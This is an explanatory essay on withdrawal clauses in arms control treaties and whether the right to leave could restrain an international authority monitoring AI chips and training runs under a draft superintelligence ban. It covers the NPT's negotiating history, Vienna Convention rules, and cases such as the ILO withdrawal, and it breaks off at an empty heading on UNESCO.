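# Withdrawal clauses as a check on an international AI monitoring authority

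## What is a withdrawal clause, and what would it be a check on?

Some proposals to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) call for a treaty in which states would promise not to build it and an international monitoring authority would check that they kept the promise. The authority would have to know where the world's AI chips are, send inspectors into the data centres that house them, and stop large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models.

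An authority with these powers could also abuse them against a state that complies with the treaty. It could steal secrets, or harass one member and spare another. States have long responded to international bodies they no longer trust by leaving them, and most arms control treaties have an article, called the withdrawal clause, that regulates how they may do so. But a dishonest member can use the same right to leave and build what the treaty forbids.

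### The parts of a withdrawal clause

A withdrawal clause can have up to five parts. The first is the grounds for leaving, which determine whose judgement counts. Some treaties let a member leave for any reason or none. Arms control treaties usually have a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state makes that decision itself, without needing a court or council to agree. This is essential if withdrawal is to restrain an authority, because a governing board that was abusing its power could refuse to approve the grounds if its approval were required.

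The notice period is the time between a state announcing that it will leave a treaty and its duties under that treaty ending. It is three months in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1970 treaty under which almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. During those months the state must still keep all its promises, including accepting inspections, and the other members can bargain with it or prepare for its departure. A long notice period protects them from a state that leaves suddenly to do what the treaty forbids, but it also makes a mistreated member wait longer to escape the authority.

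Under the NPT, a departing state must notify all the other parties and the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. The notice must include a statement of reasons that names the extraordinary events. The reasons don't have to convince anyone, but a state that left because of the inspectors would have to put its complaint in writing, where other members with the same complaint could read it.

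Finally, some duties may continue after a state withdraws. It might have to return equipment it acquired as a member, or answer for earlier breaches. The NPT does not explicitly address this. For AI, these duties may be the most important part of a withdrawal clause, since a state could spend years in a treaty in good standing and then leave with a great many chips.

### Leaving the agency and leaving the treaty

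In the nuclear field, the inspectors and the treaty have separate legal foundations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has its own statute of 1956. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) contains the promise not to acquire weapons and the duty to accept inspection. Neither text sets out the details of the inspections. Each country settled those separately with the IAEA, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft AI treaty with commentary.

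A state can therefore leave the agency without leaving the treaty. It gives up its seat and vote but must still admit inspectors, because that duty comes from the treaty and from its own agreement with the agency, both of which remain in force. Leaving the agency is a highly visible protest, but it gives the state almost no protection, because the state now has less say over the same inspectors. North Korea gave up its IAEA membership in 1994 and was still a party to the NPT years later. Taiwan likewise has no seat in the agency but allows inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, as Scher and colleagues note.

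A state can end its duty to accept inspections only by leaving the treaty. But the treaty also contains the state's promise not to build weapons, so a state that objects only to how the inspectors behave has to give up that promise too. Other governments then cannot tell from the withdrawal alone whether the state is protesting against a bad agency or starting a weapons programme. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty with using withdrawal as a check.

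### The authority on paper

No treaty with an AI inspectorate exists in late 2026, and recent talks between governments have been about much less. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi asked for more coordination on safety during the same visit, while Trump declared his opposition to any "globalist" regulation of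 AI. A UN summit in Barbados ended on 23 November with a call for a common framework within a year, which Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes as a political appeal, with no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Some companies have gone further on their own. A News's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Its competitor Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Neither step gives an outside inspector any power over a state.

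For now the authority has to be judged from drafts. The most detailed is by Scher and his co-authors, who form the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They released it in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title in July, in which they still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

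Under the draft the member states form a coalition with two organs. An Executive Council, which begins with the United States and China as its only members, sets policy, adopts the budget and acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General does the daily work, and either council member can veto its decisions. Here the agency and the treaty are a single instrument. A member has no way to quit the Technical Body and stay inside the ban, and to quit both it must give twelve months' notice. (The authors expect that a real settlement would spread over several agreements, as in the nuclear case, so this could change.)

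The central limits apply to training and are measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Members ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and are monitored, and smaller runs are unrestricted. For models that already exist when the treaty starts, the ban on further training begins at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about thirty models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

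Nobody can enforce a limit on training without knowing where the hardware is. Members must therefore bring every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which the draft puts at 990 trillion operations a second. The size of the cluster and the training limits fit together, as a little arithmetic makes clear:

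- 16 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second
- 10^22 FLOP at that speed takes about 630,000 seconds, or one week
- 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years

That assumes the chips run at full speed without a pause, which no real cluster achieves. So someone with the largest cluster allowed outside the system, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the monitoring threshold fairly quickly but would need more than two years to reach the threshold for the ban. The authority has nearly complete knowledge of clusters above that size. Members update their register of chips every 90 days. Except in an emergency, they must give 14 days' notice and get the Technical Body's approval before moving AI chips, even within their own borders.

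The inspectors can do more than count chips. Before a monitored run starts, the developer must open all its training code and data to the Technical Body. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The Technical Body also sorts research that would make general AI more capable, or AI chips more efficient, into work it monitors and work members must ban. To verify the ban, the two council members may interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If a member suspects a hidden site in another country, it can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the host state has 24 hours to grant access.

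If the council finds a violation, it can require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Members may also take these actions against non-members, and the draft denies non-members chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that withdrew would no longer face inspections, but members could still take Protective Actions against it.

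### What a member might fear

Arms control inspections have long raised fears of espionage. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a lesson for AI from this episode: each inspection would have given assurance but also a chance to spy, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection. Inspecting data centres carries the same risk, because one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking only whether a training run stayed under a threshold may ask how many chips there are, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilize computing power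 and which sites do secret work.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning monitoring that separates information about compliance from everything else, in a way the inspected state can verify for itself. He concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state. The MIRI draft has some protections of this kind. Inspectors may not remove data from a training site, and after a challenge inspection they pass on only pertinent information to the council. But under another paragraph of the same article, the Technical Body gives the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. A third country would therefore be revealing information about its most valuable industry to the two governments best placed to exploit it.

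Selective inspection follows almost directly from the voting rule. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of both council members, so neither the United States nor China can face one that it opposes, while France or Brazil can. Each council member must still accept the other's inspectors at its own monitored training runs. The smaller members get two modest protections. They have a say in which individuals inspect them, and no country can face more than twenty challenge inspections a year, though the council can change that limit.

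A member might also face stricter rules than the ones it signed. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Formal amendments also need only the council's consensus, and ordinary members have no vote on either kind of change.

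There is a legitimate reason for this power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If the research ban failed and that trend continued, a monitoring limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, and to less than one after three, to remain equally strict. An authority acting in good faith might therefore have to tighten the rules sharply, and a state subject to those rules would have trouble distinguishing this from a rival's attempt to cripple its industry.

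The risk of capture by a rival differs between members. The United States and China each hold a veto, so neither can easily turn the Technical Body against the other, and deadlock is probably the likelier danger for them. Every other member joins a body that those two governments already control. They appoint the Director-General and can recall him, pay for the regular budget, and choose whether anyone joins them on the council. The proposal's defense is that this reflects where power over AI already lies, and that fewer decision-makers can adapt the rules faster. Both points seem fair. But under this arrangement the states without a veto have the most need of an exit, and few of them matter enough to the AI industry for their departure to do much damage. The Netherlands might be an exception, because it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

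Scher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating computing power, monitoring training and tracking researchers could enable authoritarian abuse. They reply that the present race is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, and that narrow mandates, multilateral control and transparency would limit misuse. That may well be a good argument for having the treaty, but it does less to settle who would restrain the authority once it exists. A withdrawal clause also cannot check some of the abuse they describe, because only governments can withdraw, which does not help a researcher whose own government uses the treaty as an excuse to watch her.

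## What do arms control treaties say about leaving, and why?

A government that wants to leave a treaty looks first at the treaty's own withdrawal clause. If that clause is missing or incomplete, the general law of treaties applies. States codified most of that law in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which offers a mistreated member much less than a supreme-interests clause does.

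### Leaving without a clause

Article 54 of the Convention lets a state withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a state can't withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal provision unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

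The lawyers who prepared Article 56 disagreed about which treaties, by their nature, allow withdrawal. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) recounts that Sir Humphrey Waldock, who drafted rules for the UN's International Law Commission, wanted to list those that states could leave, such as alliances and trade treaties, and those that should continue indefinitely, such as disarmament treaties. His lists divided the Commission, and the compromise left the question to be argued treaty by treaty. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty without an exit clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could leave it, while the Secretary-General thought North Korea needed the consent of every other party. By 2000, North Korea was reporting to the committee again. A member trying to leave an AI treaty with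 no withdrawal clause could expect a similar argument.

A state could also claim that circumstances have changed, but Article 62 makes this hard. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the state's consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do. A state whose own breach caused the change can't rely on it. A state leaving an AI treaty would struggle to show that the change was unforeseen, since everyone who signed would have expected the technology to change quickly. Under Article 65, the state must also notify the other parties, and if any of them objects, they must seek a settlement together. Governments that were abusing an inspectorate would have good reason to object.

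Under Article 60, a party may also suspend a treaty for itself if another party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. This rule suits arms control well, but it is less useful against inspectors. An inspector who steals secrets works for an agency, so the injured state would probably have to show that another member was behind the theft.

Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. So a state can't normally drop the inspections and keep the ban, but drafters can include a clause that allows this.

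Leaving frees a state only from future duties. Under Article 70, withdrawal doesn't affect any "right, obligation or legal situation" that arose under the treaty beforehand. Helfer explains that a state therefore remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, including any during the notice period. This discourages a state from leaving to escape blame. It is less clear what happens to equipment that a state acquired lawfully, because acquiring it wasn't a breach. Drafters can settle that in advance. Many investment treaties, for example, protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends.

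These rules don't apply automatically to the NPT. The Convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it came into force for them, in 1980 at the earliest. Its rules apply to older treaties only where they are also customary law, the unwritten law that states create by consistent practice. Helfer describes it as an open question whether the default rules on exit are customary law.

### Moscow, July 1963

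The wording of the NPT's clause comes from the Moscow talks where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Americans and the British arrived with a withdrawal clause, but the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, opposed including one. He accepted that a state might have to leave, but he thought mentioning it would make a bad impression on the public, and wondered why the parties should "relish this possibility", as Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*.

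Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, was thinking of China, since the United States might have to test again if China became a nuclear danger. Gromyko had a similar reservation about France, which was already testing and might refuse to join. Lord Hailsham, for Britain, granted that it was hard to talk about divorce at a marriage. But since both sides plainly had reasons for leaving in mind, he thought it better to write them down, and he warned that without a notice requirement a party might leave suddenly.

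Harriman also had to consider the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. According to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, he told Gromyko that approval might be impossible without a withdrawal clause. The American draft he handed over, described by Harriman and Fisher in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, let a party leave only if it determined that another party had broken the treaty or that some other state had done what the treaty forbade. The party had to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice, and it had to give that notice between 60 and 120 days after the event. This timing prevented a state from acting in immediate anger or holding on to an old grievance until a convenient moment.

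The Soviets replied with a broad clause allowing withdrawal over "extraordinary circumstances". Harriman objected that this could mean almost anything and asked that a nuclear explosion be the only ground for withdrawal, as the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records. Gromyko refused any wording that pointed at a possible violator. Officials in Washington were alarmed, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the Soviet version a "totally illusory arrangement" in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, because any party could cancel it at 90 days' notice for any reason.

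Rusk also explained why he wanted a withdrawal clause when states can leave anyway. He argued that a state always has the power to abandon a treaty if its supreme interests are in danger, but has a right to do so only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty provides for withdrawal. A state that leaves without such a right lowers the standing of treaties in general. This still seems the best case for a withdrawal clause. A desperate government will leave whatever the text, but the clause at least gives it a reason to announce its departure and wait.

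The two sides settled on 22 July, partly through translation. The Soviet text now tied the events to the treaty's contents. The negotiators left the Russian as it was and changed only the English, to "extraordinary events" and "subject matter", according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. The standard withdrawal wording in arms control treaties is therefore a compromise between a government that wanted one narrow ground for withdrawal and one that had wanted no clause at all.

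### What the NPT kept and what it added

Article X.1 of the NPT, in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, opens with the same sentence as the test ban treaty's withdrawal clause in the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*. Each part of that sentence was important to somebody.

The NPT's withdrawal clause first recognises that a state may withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, trace this wording to a repeat of the Moscow argument. The Soviet Union again held that states could always leave, and feared that a detailed clause would suggest they could leave only in the way it described. The opening words address that fear, while the conditions that follow set the limits the Americans wanted. The Americans again said that the Senate would insist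 on a clause. Nielsen and Simpson find it unclear why, but Harriman had warned in 1963 that without a clause, senators might attach many reservations of their own, some of them distasteful to the Soviet Union.

The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the departing state. This helped persuade West Germany and Italy to sign. Both were concerned that NATO might dissolve and wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force. They also disliked giving up the bomb forever while the nuclear powers promised no disarmament in return. According to a US document in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified papers at George Washington University, West Germany's difficulty was its reluctance to renounce atomic power for all time without progress towards reunification. Italy proposed that members be free to leave after five years for any reason. A US position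 paper in the same archive rejected this because it would in effect limit the treaty to five years. The two allies got the supreme-interests clause instead, along with a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue.

The events a state cites for leaving must be "extraordinary" and "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". According to Nielsen and Simpson, neither superpower wanted to define these terms more exactly, because vague wording let both hint at particular countries without naming them. American officials most often gave violation by another party as an example. Rusk also mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of wars.

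Several states without nuclear weapons wanted different grounds:

- Egypt wanted to remove the state's discretion. It proposed that a state should be able to leave only if others failed to observe the treaty or if a third state was supplying somebody with nuclear weapons.
- Burma wanted failure by the nuclear powers to disarm to count as a ground.
- Brazil wanted a state to be able to leave over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" its supreme interest.
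- Nigeria wanted to include cases where the treaty's aims were being frustrated, or where a neighbour's refusal to join threatened the regional balance of power. It later proposed "important international developments" that were likely to jeopardize a country's national interests.

The final text includes none of these changes. It uses the present perfect, "have jeopardized", so on a strict reading a state can't withdraw over a danger it only predicts. But the state itself decides whether the danger has arrived, so the tense may not restrain it much.

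The NPT's drafters then added to the test ban wording the requirements that a withdrawing state notify the Security Council and state its reasons. Brazil opposed notifying the Council, arguing that withdrawal was not automatically the Council's concern and that states outside the treaty might sit on it. Mohamed Shaker, the treaty's principal historian, whose account Nielsen and Simpson rely on, thought the requirement sensible because a withdrawing state might be about to acquire a bomb. Romania wanted to remove the statement of reasons, arguing that the departing government alone should decide what its notice said.

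Most treaties don't require a state to give reasons for leaving. Helfer describes the usual notice of withdrawal as a short formal letter giving the date the state will leave. Shaker saw the NPT's additional requirements as a further check on hasty withdrawal that didn't limit the basic right to withdraw. Under the NPT, the departing state judges its own reasons, but it must have some and present them to the states most likely to dispute them. The Security Council can examine and condemn the statement of reasons, but it can't veto the withdrawal. Nielsen and Simpson think it uncertain what would follow if a state ignored the procedure altogether, and presume that the Council would decide.

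This arrangement has a large gap. The drafters were thinking of an honest member that leaves because another member has cheated or a hostile neighbour has stayed outside. According to Nielsen and Simpson, they gave little thought to a member that leaves without such a reason. American officials of the time, however, warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly acquire weapons, as declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show. North Korea's later withdrawal made this a practical problem.

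None of the grounds that Nielsen and Simpson list concerned inspectors' behaviour. The withdrawal clause is probably worded broadly enough to cover it, because Article III of the NPT contains the duty to accept inspection, so serious abuse by the IAEA would be related to the treaty's subject matter. But a state that left for this reason would be using the clause for a purpose its drafters don't seem to have discussed.

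### How much warning?

Most later arms control treaties adopted the supreme-interests wording, but their notice periods varied. The table gives the withdrawal terms in each treaty's text and the year it opened for signature. "Supreme interests" stands for the standard ground for withdrawal, extraordinary events.

| Treaty | Notice | Ground | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | None needed | One power's notice ended the treaty for all five |
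| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three months | Supreme interests | Notice to all parties |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | One year | None needed | No notice during the treaty's first year in force |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | Supreme interests | Statement of events; notice to all parties and the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Supreme interests | As in the NPT |
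| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Six months | Supreme interests | Statement of events |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Six months | Supreme interests | Statement of events |
| START (1991) | Six months | Supreme interests | Statement of events; 15-year term |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Supreme interests | As in the NPT, with notice also to the inspecting organisation's Executive Council |
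| Ottawa landmine convention (1997) | Six months | Any, with a full explanation | Notice to all parties and the Security Council; no exit during armed conflict |
| New START (2010) | Three months | Supreme interests | Statement of events; ten-year term |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months | Supreme interests | Statement of events; no exit during armed conflict |

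The NPT's three-month notice period doesn't appear to be based on any estimate of how long a state needs to build a bomb. The drafters took the figure from the test ban treaty, and Nielsen and Simpson found no notable objection to it in Shaker's history. The length seems to have been negotiable in 1963. According to a State Department telegram of 19 July, Harriman told Gromyko that day that it could be longer or shorter if the Soviets wished. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) records that at a meeting in Washington two days later, one participant accepted 60 to 90 days and favoured a shorter period. A short period suits a state that may want to answer a rival's test quickly with tests of its own, but in the NPT the same three months have to protect everyone else from a state that may be leaving to build its first weapon.

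The Washington treaty's two-year notice period was a more useful warning, since a battleship took several years to build and was hard to hide. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice but no reasons. A member with a real grievance might prefer that to defending its reasons in public, though it would have to put up with the grievance for nine months longer than under the NPT.

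### Leaving in wartime

Rusk gave the outbreak of war as a possible reason to leave the NPT, which fits the usual reasoning behind a supreme-interests clause, since few things endanger a country more than war. The reasoning is reversed for treaties that protect people in war, because they would be of little use if a state could leave once the fighting started. Helfer cites the Geneva Conventions of 1949, under which a state's notice of withdrawal during a conflict has no effect until peace has been concluded and the people the Conventions protect have been released and sent home.

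The Ottawa convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, has a similar rule in Article 20. If a departing state is engaged in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period expires, it remains a party until the conflict ends. A state that gives notice in peacetime can therefore be unable to leave if it is attacked during those six months. The nuclear ban treaty combines this rule with the supreme-interests wording, so a state may be justified in giving notice because it faces a danger of war but may then be unable to leave if war breaks out.

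The rule had its first serious test in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa convention in June, Finland in July and Poland in August, all because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. None of the five was at war, and all had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine, which was at war and had the most immediate use for mines, couldn't withdraw until the war ended. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the convention instead.

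The Ottawa Convention has no provision for suspension, so any right to suspend it must come from general treaty law. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend a treaty when changed circumstances would entitle it to withdraw, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The parties to a treaty about weapons of war could hardly have failed to foresee a war, so Ukraine's legal case for suspension looks weak.

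The conduct of six countries facing the same adversary is weak evidence, but it suggests that a bar on leaving in wartime may encourage states to leave early. Finland and its neighbours had good reason to leave while they still could, and the bar did not make Ukraine comply. The rule would also have a strange effect in an AI treaty that let members enforce it with military strikes, as the MIRI draft does. A member whose data centres the others had bombed might well be in an armed conflict with them, and would then have to stay in the treaty until the fighting stopped.

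## When does the threat to leave restrain an international agency?

A withdrawal clause can restrain an agency even if no state ever uses it. If the agency's officials expect a mistreated member to leave, and would be worse off without it, they have a reason to treat it properly. This is the best argument for letting states leave easily. It assumes that the state would leave and that the officials would be worse off as a result, and either assumption can be wrong.

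### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for this argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a firm, club or government can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Voice carries more weight when the person complaining could plausibly leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because people may leave without complaining first.

An international inspectorate could be under little pressure to improve if its most demanding members left and the others went on paying for it. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly in the 1960s even though lorries competed with it. The railway lost its sharpest critics when the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the government covered its losses.

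Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, applied Hirschman's idea of exit and voice to international law. A state that leaves a treaty loses most of its voice, because it can no longer send delegates to the treaty's conferences or put its nationals on the monitoring bodies. It has the most influence during its notice period, because the other members then have a deadline for offering it terms to stay.

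The United States used a notice period in this way in 1965, when it announced it would leave the Warsaw Convention. That treaty limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death to about $8,300. The airlines agreed to accept liability of up to $75,000 on flights to and from the United States, and the United States cancelled its notice before it took effect.

### The case for easy exit

States sign treaties without knowing how they will turn out. Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy, because it lets a state give up its commitments if the benefits prove smaller than it hoped. Such a clause should make more states willing to join, as West Germany and Italy were once the NPT had one they could accept. States may also accept more demanding commitments than they would if they could never leave, and an AI treaty would require very demanding ones.

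Easy exit also gives a state an alternative to cheating. Helfer argues that if leaving is too hard and a treaty becomes more burdensome than expected, members will break it instead, usually in secret. For AI, this may be the most persuasive argument for easy exit, because a government that feels trapped may build a hidden data centre and give the other members no warning.

Omitting a withdrawal clause does not reliably keep states in an organisation. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no such clause. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, and Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, a few years later. All of them came back within a few years. They accepted the fiction that they had only stopped taking part, and often paid some of the dues they had missed. After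 the departures from UNESCO, the United States persuaded the members to add a withdrawal clause to the organisation's constitution, and later used the clause itself.

Some lawyers are much more critical of withdrawal. Helfer quotes Wilfred Jenks, who in 1969 called the practice of leaving treaties "a mask for anarchy". Helfer himself objects that states may leave, or threaten to, whenever a treaty becomes inconvenient, and that members that want to cooperate will invest less in a treaty that others may abandon. The League of Nations let members leave on two years' notice, and Germany, Italy and Japan all did so in the 1930s, escaping even the mild sanctions that the League had tried to impose. Their departures are part of the reason the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause.

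How much a state gives up by leaving depends on what the treaty provides. A country that quits a trade agreement loses its lower tariffs, so drafters can allow free exit with little fear that anyone will use it. But a country that quits a climate treaty still benefits from everyone else's lower emissions. A ban on superintelligence looks more like the climate treaty, since a ban that works protects non-members too. The MIRI draft would reserve access to AI chips for members, so that a state would lose something by leaving.

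Helfer's account of exit as bargaining power best fits treaties whose members all need a common rule, such as a single language for air traffic control, and disagree only about which rule to choose. No state gains by leaving such a treaty, so one that threatens to leave must want the rule changed. In arms control, a state may gain a great deal by leaving, so the other members can't be sure that it wants a better agreement at all.

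### When is the threat credible?

A small calculation makes the difficulty clearer. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and doesn't come from Hirschman or Helfer. Suppose that membership is worth V to a state when the agency behaves well. Leaving is worth W, the state's outside option, meaning what it can expect once it has left, counting sanctions, attack and the reactions of other states. Overreach by the agency costs the state x. Staying is then worth V − x, and the state does better by leaving when:

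- V − x < W, or equivalently x > V − W

So V − W is the most overreach the state will tolerate, and it can't credibly threaten to leave over anything less. The table sets V at 10 and compares three states. The last column shows the effect of a penalty of 5 on any state that leaves, whatever its reasons.

| State | Outside option W | Overreach it tolerates | Overreach it tolerates with a penalty of 5 |
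|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: fears superintelligence whoever builds it | 2 | Up to 8 | Up to 13 |
| Hopeful: expects to win a race | 9 | Up to 1 | Up to 6 |
| Confident: expects to win and to gain more than the treaty offers | 11 | None: it leaves anyway | Up to 4 |

If the cautious state's departure might start the race it fears, it has little to gain by leaving, so the agency can impose burdens almost as great as the benefits of membership before that state would leave. The hopeful state will leave over a minor grievance. The threat to leave therefore restrains the agency most when it comes from the state most inclined to race. But the confident state would leave even if the agency had done nothing wrong, so its threat doesn't restrain the agency.

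A penalty for leaving keeps the confident state in the treaty, but it also makes the cautious state tolerate some overreach that does more harm than membership is worth. The penalty may also be smaller than the drafters intended. American law has long authorised trade sanctions against countries that defy the limits set by the International Whaling Commission, including countries that have left it. The studies that Helfer cites found that the United States had never imposed them, because it had more important business with Japan and Russia.

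The value of the outside option also depends on why a state leaves. Helfer argues that other governments judge a departure by whether they see a fair response to changed circumstances or an attempt to escape a bargain. If inspectors had clearly stolen secrets, other governments might sympathise with the victim and not punish it. In the example, that might raise the cautious state's W from 2 to 5 and cut the overreach it tolerates from 8 to 5. This would strengthen the check, but the victim would have to prove the abuse in public, and the proof may itself be secret.

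An agency can't observe W directly, so a cautious state could bluff about leaving. A convincing bluff would require chips, engineers and a plan for using them. A treaty that relies on the threat of withdrawal to restrain its inspectors therefore gives every member a reason to stay ready to race, even those that don't want to race.

Laboratory evidence also suggests, though weakly, that the wrong players leave. Helfer describes an experiment by John Orbell and colleagues (1984) in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player gains by exploiting the others but everyone does better if all cooperate. The experimenters offered a fixed payment to anyone who left. They expected the cooperators to take it, because cooperators earn less than the people exploiting them, but more of the exploiters left. The experimenters concluded that the cooperators felt some duty to the group.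 A government that joined a treaty out of conviction could well show the same reluctance, although the experiment tested individuals playing for small sums.

### What does the agency stand to lose?

A credible threat to leave restrains the agency only if losing the member would harm the agency, or the governments that control it, more than the overreach benefits them.

The threat to leave did not change the UN Human Rights Committee's position in its dispute with Trinidad and Tobago over the death penalty. Trinidad objected to international human rights bodies' interpretations of their treaties, which in practice stopped it from executing anyone. In 1998 it left the agreement that let prisoners complain to the committee, then rejoined with a reservation that excluded death penalty cases. The committee ruled the reservation invalid, and Trinidad left permanently in 2000. Its threat was credible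 because it had already left once, but the committee had no budget or enforcement power that depended on Trinidad's membership.

The United States fared no better with the International Court of Justice in 2005, when it left an optional agreement that let the court hear disputes about foreigners under arrest. It had faced three such cases, all about foreign prisoners on death row. It remained bound by the underlying treaty on consular rights, and a State Department official promised to comply with the judgments already made. Helfer reads this as an attempt to limit the damage to the country's reputation. The withdrawal is a rare example of a state escaping a monitor while keeping the duty that the monitor supervised, an option the NPT does not offer. But it ended only the court's power over future American cases and gave the judges no reason to decide other countries' cases differently.

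### The International Labour Organization, 1975–80

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets labour standards and is unusual in giving votes to employers and trade unions as well as governments. In November 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave the two years' notice that its constitution requires. He complained that:

- communist governments were controlling delegates who should have been independent
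- the ILO criticised some countries' human rights records and ignored others'
- it condemned members without following its own procedures
- it spent too much time on political quarrels that had nothing to do with labour.

American trade unions had pressed for the move. The notice period didn't settle the dispute, and the United States left in November 1977.

The ILO lost about a quarter of its budget and had to cut its programme. The United States rejoined in February 1980. President Carter said at the time that a majority of the members had strengthened the independence of employer and worker delegates, investigated human rights violations in several countries, including the Soviet Union, and reduced political disputes. He had an interest in presenting the return as a victory, but these changes closely match the original complaints, and Helfer counts the episode as a successful use of exit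 to gain voice.

The United States could do this because it was the largest contributor and because many other members, especially in Western Europe, wanted the same reforms. It also risked little. The ILO couldn't send inspectors into American factories without Washington's consent, and a state that leaves remains bound only by the labour conventions it has ratified, of which the United States had ratified very few. In the earlier calculation, V and W were close together because membership wasn't worth much, and a state can more easily threaten to leave an agency it doesn't need.

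A similar tactic worked on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. In September 1982 its annual conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States, again the largest contributor, walked out and suspended its participation. It returned early in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel remained a full member. However, the dispute was over a seat at a conference rather than the conduct of an inspection.

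### UNESCO

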